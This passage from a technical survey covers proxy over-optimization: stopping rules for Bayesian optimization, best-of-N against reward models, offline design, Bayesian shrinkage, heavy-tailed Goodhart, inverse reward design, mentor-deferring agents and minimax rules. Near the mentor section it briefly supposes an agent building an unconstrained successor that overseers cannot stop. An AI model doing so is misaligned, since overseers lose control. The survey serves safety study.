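The gap can stay large even when the best setting is obvious. Suppose one setting's value lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and no other setting has an upper bound above 0.70. The regret is zero, but the gap is 0.10. Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, avoids this problem by estimating the probability of low regret directly. The program stops when it finds a setting x for which

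P(best possible value − value at x ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

under the Gaussian process. The designer chooses the tolerance ε and the risk δ.

The program estimates the probability by drawing random functions that fit the data. For each one, it searches for the maximum and checks whether the value at x is within ε of it. The estimate is the share of draws that pass. Wilson divides δ between the model's uncertainty and the sampling error in this estimate. With δ = 5 percent and an even split, the share has to exceed 97.5 percent. The program keeps drawing until a confidence interval for the share lies entirely above or below that level, so clear cases need few draws.

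Wilson proves that the search eventually stops if the queries come arbitrarily close to every setting. The variance then shrinks toward zero everywhere, and so does the probability that the setting with the highest mean has a regret above ε. The returned setting meets the (ε, δ) requirement, but only if the model is right.

The experiments used δ = 5 percent. The table gives the median number of queries and, in parentheses, the share of runs that ended within ε of the optimum. The last column gives the smallest fixed budget that would have succeeded in 95 percent of runs, a budget that only someone who knew the answers could choose.

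| Problem | Wilson's rule | Confidence gap | Ideal fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random function, 4 inputs, little noise | 64 (99%) | 51 (97%) | 64 |
| Same, more noise | 86 (96%) | 256 (100%) | 94 |
| Little noise, kernel fitted to the data | 61 (88%) | 41 (66%) | 79 |
| Tuning XGBoost | 28 (99%) | 90 (100%) | 8 |
| Hartmann function, 6 inputs | 40 (64%) | 38 (67%) | none |

In the first two rows, the program knew the kernel that had generated the function. Wilson's rule met its target in both, while the gap rule used its full allowance of 256 queries under the higher noise. In the third row, where the program had to estimate the kernel, both rules stopped too early. On the Hartmann function, a standard test problem, the program overestimated how smooth the function was in a third of the runs and settled on a local optimum. No model-based rule that Wilson tested succeeded in more than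 67 percent of runs on this function. *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (2026) is later work on rules of this type.

### Stopping when a query costs more than it should gain

A tolerance says nothing about price. Someone may accept a regret of 0.01 when removing it would cost a month of computing, but not when it would cost a minute. A cost rule compares the two directly. Let b be the best value found so far. The expected improvement at a setting x is the average of max(f(x) − b, 0), where f(x) is the unknown value there. For a normal distribution this is

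EI(x) = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, stop when EI(x) is at most the query's cost c(x) at every unmeasured setting.

Suppose the chemist's best yield is now 0.80 and two candidates remain. The chemist has converted the price of each experiment into units of yield.

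| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Cost | Expected improvement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.0115 | 0.805 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 | 0.0227 | 0.774 |

B has the larger expected improvement but isn't worth its cost. A's expected improvement exceeds its cost by 0.0015, so the chemist runs A. Suppose it yields 0.82. If the result carries no information about B, B's expected improvement falls to 0.018 and the search ends. If the result raises B's mean to 0.76 and lowers its standard deviation to 0.14, B's expected improvement is 0.031 and the chemist should run B too.

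The last column of the table comes from *Pandora's box*, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979. A person faces closed boxes, each with a known opening price and a prize from a known distribution. They may open any number of boxes but keep only one prize. The index of a box is the value g at which the average of max(prize − g, 0) equals the price. The best strategy is to open boxes from the highest index to the lowest and stop when the best prize so far, b, is at least as high as every remaining index. Expected improvement falls as b rises, so a box's index exceeds b exactly when its expected improvement over b exceeds its price. The index rule and the cost rule therefore stop at the same point.

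*Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) uses the index as an acquisition function and restates the optimality result for this problem. The result requires independent boxes, but in a Gaussian process each measurement changes the estimates for nearby points. For correlated settings, Xie and colleagues prove only that the expected outcome, net of costs, is no worse than stopping after the first measurement. This holds because each later query has an expected improvement at least equal to its cost. The theorem also bounds the expected total cost, so a designer with a fixed budget can scale up the costs in the rule until the bound is within the budget.

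Such a rule can still stop much too early, because it looks only one query ahead. Suppose the best value so far is 0.5, and exactly one of 100 untested settings is worth 1 while the rest are worth 0. Testing any of them has an expected improvement of 0.005, so if each query costs 0.01, the rule stops. Now suppose another setting has a low value, but its exact result reveals which of the 100 is worth 1. Two queries would then gain 0.5 for a total cost of 0.02, but the rule never selects the first because its expected improvement is zero. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) examines when one-step lookahead is enough.

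Xie and colleagues tested their rule on LCBench, a benchmark with 2,000 hyperparameter configurations for each of 35 datasets. They scored seven stopping rules by regret plus weighted computing time, using three different weights. With the index as acquisition function, their rule came first on 20 to 29 percent of the datasets and in the top three on 60 to 74 percent. If the rules were equally good, these shares would be about 14 and 43 percent. With expected improvement per unit cost as the acquisition function, their rule did somewhat better. It also stopped before the cap of 200 queries in 584 of 600 runs.

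In a second benchmark, on neural network design, simple heuristics did best on two of three datasets. One of them stops when the best value hasn't changed for five queries. The cost rule also needed safeguards against stopping too early. Xie and colleagues didn't let any rule stop during the first 20 queries, while the surrogate was still unstable, and on some problems they averaged the stopping signal over 20 queries.

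### Pandora's box and best-of-N

Drawing answers from a language model also resembles opening boxes, where each box takes the same amount of compute to open and has the same distribution of scores. Every box then has the same index, and the optimal strategy is to draw until an answer's score reaches it. Easy prompts may need only a few draws, whereas best-of-N always draws N answers.

The distribution of scores is unknown in advance and differs between prompts. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi estimate it during sampling (*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, 2025). Their algorithm fits an exponential curve to the upper half of the scores so far, calculates an upper confidence bound on the threshold, and stops when the best answer's score exceeds that bound. To make prompts comparable, it measures each score relative to an estimate of the prompt's 99th percentile.

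Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. A variant that aims for a given quality level needed 15 to 35 percent fewer answers than best-of-N needed to reach the same level. With equal average compute, the adaptive method won more than 54 percent of comparisons at most settings of the penalty per answer. They measured quality by the reward model's scores throughout.

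The saving in computation is real, but the method provides no protection against a wrong reward model. In the original problem, opening a box reveals the prize. Here it reveals only a proxy score, so the optimality theorem applies to the proxy. In the three-answer example, the threshold depends on the price c of a draw:

| Price per draw | Stops at | Average draws | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
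| Above 0.032 | First answer | 1 | 0.522 |
| 0.002 to 0.032 | First good or flawed answer | 10 | 0.72 |
| Below 0.002 | First flawed answer | 100 | 0 |

At the middle prices, the rule does better than best-of-10, which has a true value of 0.62 for the same average number of draws. But if the price falls from 0.003 to 0.0015, the true value drops from 0.72 to 0, because a lower price makes the program more selective and the most selective policy does worst in this example.

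The boundaries 0.002 and 0.032 are the same as those for the quantilizer's hidden cost k. Stopping at the first answer in the top fraction q gives the same distribution as a quantilizer and takes 1/q draws on average. If each draw has computing cost c, the expected score minus computing costs is (proxy score) − c/q, which has the same form as the quantilizer's guarantee, (proxy score) − k/q. A designer who has a bound k on the average hidden cost of a reference answer can therefore add k to c. If the score distribution is known, the stopping rule then maximizes the guaranteed true value minus computing costs.

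### When no more queries are possible

In offline model-based optimization, the designer has only a table of past experiments and must propose new designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, without testing any along the way. The simplest method fits a neural network to the table and changes a design step by step in the direction that raises its predicted value. No new measurements correct the network's errors, so over-optimization is again unchecked.

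Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, adapt the idea behind conservative Q-learning to this problem. During training, their program repeatedly takes designs from the table and improves each one by 50 steps against the current network. It then adjusts the network to reduce

½ × (mean squared error on the table) + α × (average prediction for the improved designs − average prediction for the table).

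The second term lowers predictions where the search is likely to go. The program sets α automatically by limiting the difference in brackets. After training, it starts from the best design in the table and takes 50 steps, the same number as in training. This limit keeps the final search in the region where training has lowered the predictions, so it is also a form of early stopping.

If α is large enough, the average prediction for the improved designs is at most their average true value. The proof assumes that the true objective changes at a limited rate and that the network trains in an idealized way. The proof doesn't show that the automatically chosen α is large enough. The bound for a single final design also needs an extra allowance.

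On seven design tasks, the conservative models had an average normalized score of 0.985. Plain gradient ascent scored 0.750 with one network and 0.852 with the average of several. Plain ascent failed worst on tasks with continuous designs. For an ant-like robot, it scored 0.293, although the table already contained a design that scored 0.565. On the three tasks with protein, DNA or RNA sequences, it did about as well as the conservative models or slightly better. Trabucco and colleagues scored each method by the best of 128 proposed designs. This test is generous because a method can score well even if the other 127 designs are useless. It suits a laboratory that can test 128 candidates at the end, but not a designer who can build only one.

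Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the network to rank good designs above worse ones instead of predicting their values. Their method had the best average rank among seven recent ones on five tasks. Progress since 2021 is uneven, however. On a superconductor task, the best of the seven scored 0.514, while plain ascent had scored 0.518 in the earlier comparison. (Both comparisons put the best design in the table at about 0.40, so the scales appear to match.)

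Lyu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on ranking errors that grows with the distance between near-optimal designs and the data. An upper bound can't show that every method must fail, so it doesn't establish the intrinsic limit of offline design that they describe. In one of their own experiments, a network trained on the worst 60 percent of points from a smooth function of two variables still located all of the function's three peaks. But a designer can't usually tell from the table whether the true objective is that regular. Choi (2026) takes another approach in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, attaching a calibrated lower bound to each proposed design.

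### When the Gaussian process is wrong

The rules for stopping a sequence of queries rely on the surrogate's uncertainty estimates. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, analyze the case where the true objective lies outside the class of functions the kernel allows but is within ε of some function in that class at every setting. This ε bounds the model's misfit and is unrelated to Wilson's tolerance.

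The misfit biases the estimated mean, and the usual bounds don't allow for it. Bogunovic and Krause widen them on each side by

ε × √(t/λ) × σ(x),

where t is the number of measurements and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. With a prior variance of 1, σ²(x) can't fall below λ/(t + λ), even if every measurement is at x. The extra width is therefore never much less than ε once t is large. A gap rule with these wider bounds won't stop if its tolerance is well below 2ε. With the ordinary bounds it can stop, but its guarantee no longer holds.

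If the model is right, the average regret per query goes to zero for common kernels. If the model has a misfit of ε, the bound on average regret has an extra term of order ε√γ, where γ is the most information the measurements could provide about the function. For a linear model with d inputs, γ grows like d log t, where t is the number of queries. An average regret of order ε is unavoidable in general, so more queries can't remove it.

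The widened bounds require a known ε. A second algorithm from Bogunovic and Krause doesn't need ε and achieves the same regret bound, up to logarithmic factors. It works in rounds, each twice as long as the last. Within a round, it measures the remaining setting with the largest σ, whatever the results so far. At the end of the round, it discards every setting whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound, then starts the next round with a fresh surrogate. Because it uses the ordinary bounds, it may discard the best setting, but the proof shows that a nearly optimal one remains. The algorithm limits regret but doesn't estimate ε, so it doesn't show the designer how much regret is left when the queries end.

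The failed runs on the Hartmann function reached a value of 3.20, which fell short of the optimum of 3.32 by more than the tolerance of 0.1, and nothing in the surrogate revealed the shortfall. Wilson recommends priors that favor less smooth functions with larger variance, which make the program slower to rule out untested regions. A poorly fitted surrogate can also keep the search going far too long, so Wilson advises setting a large fixed budget as a second stopping rule.

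## Bayesian decision rules: act on what the proxy score is evidence for

A designer can treat a proxy score as evidence about an option's true value, not as the value itself. This requires a prior, the distribution of true values across options before any scores are observed, and a likelihood, the distribution of scores for an option with a given true value. Bayes' theorem combines these with the observed scores to give a posterior distribution over each option's true value. The designer then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean.

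If the prior and likelihood are correct, no other rule that uses the same scores has a higher expected true value, and the designer needs no separate stopping rule. The *AISC team report* (2023), by a group at the research program AI Safety Camp, explains why a wider search then does no harm. Let V(a) be the true value of option a, V̂(a) its posterior mean, and a* the option with the highest posterior mean. The scores determine a*, so given those scores, the average true value of a* is V̂(a*) by definition. Averaging over all possible scores gives

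E[V(a*)] = E[V̂(a*)].

On average, the chosen option is therefore worth what the designer expects, however many options there are. Raw scores lack this property even when they are unbiased, because an unbiased score is right on average for a given true value, and the designer knows only the score.

In the three-answer example, a designer who knew that every score of 1.0 belongs to a flawed answer would assign the answers posterior means of 0.5, 0.8 and 0. If best-of-N selects by these means, the expected true value of its choice is 0.72 at N = 14, 0.79 at N = 42 and 0.80 at N = 100. If it selects by the raw scores, the expected true value falls from 0.63 at N = 14 to 0.29 at N = 100.

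### Shrinking scores toward the average

Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance τ², and each score u is the true value v plus an independent normal error with variance s². The posterior density of v is then proportional to

exp(−(v − m)²/(2τ²) − (u − v)²/(2s²)).

Completing the square in v shows that this is a normal density with mean

m + λ(u − m), where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²).

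The rule shrinks each score toward the average by the factor λ, the share of the variance in scores that reflects true differences.

Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of correction for the optimizer's curse. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, λ is 0.5. On average, the highest of three scores is then 1.20 above m, but the option with that score is worth only 0.60 above m, as the formula gives. With 30 options, the figures are 2.89 and 1.44. If all the options are worth the same, τ is zero and every posterior mean equals m.

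When all the errors have the same variance, shrinking corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. When some scores are noisier than others, it can also change the choice. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the correction, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on each box shows the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. One label reads 50 and is exact, because its dice have only one side. The other nine labels use 20-sided dice and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

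These nine labels have a mean of 48.6 and a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so λ is about 0.07. The label of 60 shrinks to an estimate of 49.4, so the exact box is the better choice. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the other nine.

The calculation takes its prior from the labels, which statisticians call a hierarchical approach. This approach matters because the right amount of shrinkage depends on how far apart the true values are. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* notes that Smith and Winkler also used one. Mudd and colleagues (2025) study online experiments, where companies use the same data to pick a winning product change and to measure its effect. They give each experiment its own shrinkage factor, which makes the result less sensitive to the choice of prior.

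### How likely the top score has to be real

The designer in the three-answer example doesn't know that high scores are false. Suppose an answer with a score of 1.0 is really worth 1 with probability p and is otherwise worthless. Its posterior mean is p, so it beats the good answer only if p exceeds 0.8. If an answer with a false score is worth −20 instead of 0, the posterior mean is p − 20(1 − p), and p must exceed 20.8/21, or about 0.99.

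The designer can estimate p by checking top-scoring answers. If the designer initially treats every value of p as equally likely, four checks that all find a real answer raise the estimate to 5/6, which is enough when a false answer is worth nothing. When a false answer is worth −20, the designer needs 104 such checks. A score of 1.0 occurs once in 100 draws, so the program would have to generate about 400 answers in the first case and 10,400 in the second.

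An error of 0.01 in p also shifts the top answer's posterior mean by 0.21 in the second case, compared with 0.01 in the first.

### Tail shape as evidence

Under the normal formula, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, but this result depends on the tails of the error distribution. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of options and 10 for the other 1%.

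| Score | Posterior mean if all errors were ordinary | Correct posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.08 |

An ordinary error and an ordinary true value hardly ever add up to 8, but a large error can easily produce that score by itself. A score of 8 is therefore strong evidence of a large error and almost no evidence about the true value. Under the correct rule, a score of about 4.3 is preferable to any higher score in the table.

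Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the general pattern. Suppose the true value and the error are independent, and both have densities proportional to exp(−|x|^c). If c is above 1, as for a normal distribution (c = 2), the most likely way to reach a high total is an equal split between the two. If c is below 1, the most likely way is for one of them to supply nearly everything. For example, when c is ½ and the total is 100, an equal split has a density proportional to exp(−2√50), or about exp(−14.1), while putting everything into one of them gives exp(−10), which is about 63 times as high.

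In the heavy-tailed case, a high total is either almost entirely true value or almost entirely error, with even odds. If the error has the heavier tail, a high total is almost entirely error, so the score is almost no evidence about true value. This also causes the catastrophic Goodhart that Kwa and colleagues later found under KL penalties.

Bayesian statisticians have studied this same effect, treating it as a conflict between sources of information. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi review proofs that some models completely discard one source as the conflict grows. They warn that the results don't yet cover models as complex as those in routine use.

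The posterior mean of the true value can rise and fall repeatedly as the proxy score increases, so the best score isn't always the one just before a single decline. The AISC team simulated such a case, with errors that cluster around −1, 0 and 1 and true values spread evenly over a limited range. If that range is −0.5 to 0.5, a score of 0.4 most likely belongs to an option worth about 0.4, but a score of 0.6 most likely belongs to one worth about −0.4, which the proxy overrates by about 1.

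A reviewer of Kwa and Thomas's post objects that errors and true values are rarely independent. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of lifelike statues. A Bayesian can allow for this with a likelihood that depends on the kind of option, so that a high score counts for less when the kind is unfamiliar. The designer still needs some idea of which kinds are unfamiliar and how badly the proxy might do on them.

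### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the Bayesian approach to hand-written rewards. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind when she writes the reward function, so it includes no penalty for lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through any lava it meets. *Inverse Reward Design* instead treats the written reward as evidence of what she wants, given the maps she had in mind.

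In their model, the reward for a path is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of grass cells. Let w be the true weights, and let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's path on the training maps when it follows the written reward. The designer is more likely to write a reward that leads to good behavior on those maps, so the posterior is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

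where β reflects how good she is at writing rewards and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written. No training path touches lava, so the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. The robot learns how she trades off grass against distance, and it stays completely unsure about lava.

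Choosing by posterior mean ignores this uncertainty. Because the reward is linear in the weights, averaging over the possible weights gives the same plan as using the average weights. Suppose the lava weight is equally likely to be −10 or +10, and a shortcut across one lava cell saves two steps worth 1 each. The average lava weight is 0, so the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. They draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the worst weights in the sample, which keeps the robot off the lava.

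This step departs from the Bayesian rule. If the two lava weights were equally likely, taking the shortcut would be correct on average. Most people would object that unfamiliar terrain is more likely to wreck a robot than to help it, but the prior could include that knowledge. If −10 has a probability of 0.7, the average weight is −4 and the robot goes around the lava without any risk aversion. Risk aversion makes up for a prior that leaves this knowledge out, but it applies to every unknown alike. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

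Like the pessimistic rule for human comparisons, planning for the worst case requires a reference point. If the reference point is option B's features, B scores 0 under all weights, and option A wins only if it is better than B under every sampled weight. In the experiments, the average features from the training maps worked best as the reference. Choosing the worst sampled weights separately at each step also worked better than choosing them once for a whole path, because no single sample then had to contain a bad weight for every kind of terrain.

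In the harder experiments, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers. The researchers fitted the written reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells, then tested the robot on maps that were 5 percent lava. The Bayesian robot entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which had to label lava as one of the three familiar types. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward, and it assumes the designer's mistakes are random rather than systematic.

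### The value of asking first

A robot that is unsure about lava could ask its designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be essential. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops these questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines them with risk-averse planning.

The Bayesian approach puts a value on asking a question. In the three-answer example, suppose the program has both a good answer and one with a score of 1.0. Without asking, it can expect 0.8 or the posterior mean of the top answer, whichever is higher. If it can ask whether the top answer is real, it gets 1 with probability p and otherwise falls back on the good answer, which averages 0.8 + 0.2p. The question is worth at most the difference between these two expected values.

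| Probability that the top answer is real | Value of asking if a false one is worth 0 | Value of asking if a false one is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.198 |
| 0.999 | 0.0008 | 0.021 |

Asking is most valuable when the program is nearly undecided about which answer to give, which happens at 99 percent certainty when the stakes are high. Asking is never worth more than 0.2, because the program can always give the good answer instead. As with the cost rule in Bayesian optimization, the program should ask only if the value of asking exceeds its cost.

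If flawed answers fool the designer as well as the raters, the reply is always "real" and asking is worth nothing.

### Agents that defer to a mentor

An agent that acts over a long period can hand control to a trusted person or program whenever it is too unsure. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyze an idealized agent of this type. It has a posterior over models of the world and a mentor who can act in its place. At each step it does the following:

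1. Take the most probable world models, one after another, until their total probability exceeds β, for example 0.95.
2. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of these models.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor from the posterior, and estimate how well the mentor would do.
4. Hand over to the mentor if that estimate beats the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

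In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of a handover goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety theorem. Let E be any event that has never happened and that a program of limited complexity could recognize. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world model and c depends on how complicated E is. The designers don't have to know what E is.

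The proof uses a modified model, similar to the kind Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later used to argue against KL budgets. It matches the true model until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, so data from before E can't rule it out without also ruling out the true model. If β is high enough, the modified model stays in the set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

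The required β can be extremely close to 1. If describing E takes 20 extra bits, c is about one in a million. With w = 0.5, a 99 percent guarantee then needs 1 − β to be about 5 in a billion. The guarantee also applies to only one event at a time, and it no longer covers E once the mentor has caused it. However, the agent need not become a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

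*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets a similar result without taking a worst case over models. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is large. The agent maximizes expected reward in the ordinary Bayesian way. After a long run of good rewards, it can gain little by trying something new but could lose a lot. If it gives probability P to a future in which every reward is −L, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)P. A mentor takes over whenever the expected value is −1 or lower, so with L = 999, giving that future a probability of 0.2 percent is enough to trigger a takeover. Mentors also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent learns what they can do.

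Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent nearly matches or beats its best mentor at all but a shrinking fraction of steps. Cohen and Hutter had proved only a long-run result for a single mentor and didn't give a rate. The safety guarantee depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes an event E. If L is at least 2^(K + C), for some constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is 1,000 times this threshold, the agent can't cause E on its own initiative until E has happened 36 times.

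That caution may require a very large number of safety handovers. For an event that takes 30 bits to recognize, L must be at least a billion, even ignoring C. The expected number of handovers is at most L × ln(1/w)/(1 − γ), where w is again the prior probability of the true environment and γ is the discount factor. If w is one in a million and γ is 0.99, this bound is about 1.5 trillion steps. The real number may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

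Both agents need mentors who never cause the disaster themselves, including in situations the agent has led them into. Neither agent distinguishes good novelty from bad, so it may fail to make a harmless breakthrough that no mentor could achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen add that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### What if the prior leaves out the truth?

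The theorems about deferring agents assume that the agent's prior gives the true world some probability. Ebtekar and Cohen satisfy this assumption by including every computable environment, so no computer can run their agent. A practical program has to use a smaller set of environments.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes regressional Goodhart. The proof that selection does no harm assumes that the prior is objectively correct. If it isn't, the posterior mean is just another proxy, and maximizing it can lead to regressional Goodhart again. The AISC team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. In the example with rare large errors, an analyst who follows the Bayesian rule exactly but assumes that all errors are ordinary expects an option with a score of 8 to be worth 4, when it is worth 0.08 on average.

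Demski suggests requiring calibration, which means that past estimates at each level were right on average. Bayesian estimates aren't always calibrated. Calibration also comes from experience, so it gives little protection at extreme scores that the program has rarely encountered.

Including the true objective among the candidates may not be enough either. Suppose the designer's real objective has a probability of 0.3, a rival has 0.7, and the two compete for a fixed resource. If value is proportional to the resource, maximizing expected value gives everything to the rival. Demski concludes that an objective needs a probability above one half to be sure of any consideration. Stuart Armstrong, whose work on uncertain objectives Demski was criticizing, replies that the loss is limited if true value falls steeply when something important runs short. For example, if value is the square root of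 the resource, the best split gives the real objective 16 percent of the resource and 39 percent of its maximum value. So the designer also needs to know something about how value changes with the resource.

Defenders of the Bayesian rule can reply that every alternative replaces the prior with another assumption. A quantilizer needs a bound on the average hidden harm of reference answers, a chi-squared penalty needs a mean squared error, and the geometric stopping rule needs an angle. None of these rules is useful if its number is badly wrong. But the rules don't all do equally badly when their assumptions fail. For example, if the designer believes that 90 percent of top-scoring answers are real, the Bayesian rule always gives the top answer.

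| Rule | True value if 90 percent are real | True value if none are real |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, assuming 90 percent | 0.90 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The quantilizer gives up 0.09 if the belief is right and saves 0.72 if it is wrong.

A Bayesian would say that the designer should have accounted for the chance of being wrong. If r is the probability that no top-scoring answer is real, the top answer has an expected value of 0.9(1 − r), which is below 0.8 when r exceeds one in nine. The rule then always gives the good answer, which has a true value of 0.8 in both cases. This beats the quantilizer in the bad case and nearly matches it in the good one. This approach works only for doubts that the designer thinks of and weighs about right. The AISC team doubts that adding layers of beliefs about beliefs would help, because the first distribution was already supposed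 to include everything the designer knew.

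## Minimax rules and the worst case behind each method

A designer who can't say how likely the proxy is to be wrong can list the objectives that might be the true one and judge each policy by how well it does under the least favorable of them. That list is the *uncertainty set*. Most of the rules described so far judge policies this way for some uncertainty set, even when their inventors derived them another way. The set shows what a designer has to believe before relying on the rule.

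### Two worst-case criteria

The *maximin* criterion picks the policy whose lowest true value over the uncertainty set is highest, and that value is the maximin value. *Minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret under each possible objective is the shortfall from the best policy for that objective. Suppose the true objective is either A or B:

| Policy | Value under A | Value under B | Lowest value | Largest regret |
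|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ambitious | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Maximin picks the cautious policy to avoid losing 0.05 under A. Minimax regret picks the ambitious one, because caution could forgo 0.50 under B.

If we add an objective C under which both policies are worth 0, both lowest values drop to 0 and maximin can no longer separate the policies, but their largest regrets stay the same. Minimax regret has a different problem, which is that adding a policy nobody would pick can change its choice. If a third policy is worth 1.00 under A and 0 under B, the largest regrets become 0.50 for the cautious policy, 0.55 for the ambitious one and 1.00 for the third, so the choice switches from the ambitious policy to the cautious one.

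*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared minimax regret with maximin on randomly generated problems with 50 unknown reward values. A program asked the user questions to narrow down those values. Policies chosen by minimax regret had much lower true regret than the maximin policies, but maximin was far quicker to compute, since it takes only a pair of linear programs. With minimax regret, the program needed fewer than two questions per unknown value, on average, to find a policy it could prove optimal.

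Regret can also direct training toward informative cases. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an agent trains on many game levels, only a few of which distinguish the true goal from a proxy goal that usually coincides with it. An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, so if the agent pursues the proxy goal, the adversary tends to pick the distinguishing levels. In one game, where 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, agents trained with every regret-based method learned the true goal, while agents trained on randomly sampled levels did not. But the adversary needs an estimate of regret under the true goal, which designers with only a proxy don't have.

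### Is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color pays. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less likely than one half. A person would behave this way if they thought the second urn's probability of red could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and valued each bet by its worst-case expected payoff. A bet that pays $100 on either color would then be worth $40 on the second urn and $50 on the first.

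*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) gives the conditions under which a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. Ordinary expected utility theory requires that mixing two options with the same third option never changes which is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option is a sure outcome, because mixing with an uncertain option can remove ambiguity. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions, tossing a fair coin to decide which color to bet on gives a one-half chance of winning whatever the proportions are. A second axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either. Together with standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, these two axioms are necessary and sufficient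 for the worst-case ranking.

The theorem shows that worst-case choice is coherent, but not which set of possibilities to use. If the set includes every possible urn, a bet on either color is worth nothing under this rule, because the worst case is an urn with no balls of that color.

The charge of excessive caution applies here because maximin ignores how plausible each objective in the set is. It would still select the cautious policy if 999 objectives resembled B and only one resembled A. Adding an objective to the set can lower a policy's guaranteed value but never raise it, and if the set has no limits, no policy guarantees anything. Defenders can reply that optimization makes bad cases more likely than chance would, because it favors options that the proxy overrates. This is a reason to take large errors seriously, but it doesn't justify an unlimited set.

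### Deriving each rule's uncertainty set

Let w(y) be the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) and e(y) the amount by which the proxy overrates answer y. The policy's true value is its proxy score minus the average of w × e under the reference distribution. The guaranteed value is therefore the proxy score minus the largest value this average can take over the errors the designer allows.

- **Each error is at most b(y).** The worst case sets every error to its limit. The guaranteed value is the policy's average of score minus b(y), and the best policy always takes the option with the highest lower confidence bound.
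- **The error is a non-negative cost that averages at most k.** As in the proof that quantilization is optimal, the worst case puts the whole cost on the answer with the largest ratio, so the loss is k times that ratio.
- **The mean squared error is at most ε².** By Cauchy-Schwarz, the largest loss is ε√C, where C is coverage. The error that attains it is proportional to w, so the worst objective penalizes each answer in proportion to how much the policy has boosted it.

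The weaker the limit on single errors, the more heavily the guarantee has to penalize large ratios. At the other extreme, if the designer knows only that no error exceeds b, every policy loses at most b, so maximizing the proxy without restraint has the best guarantee.

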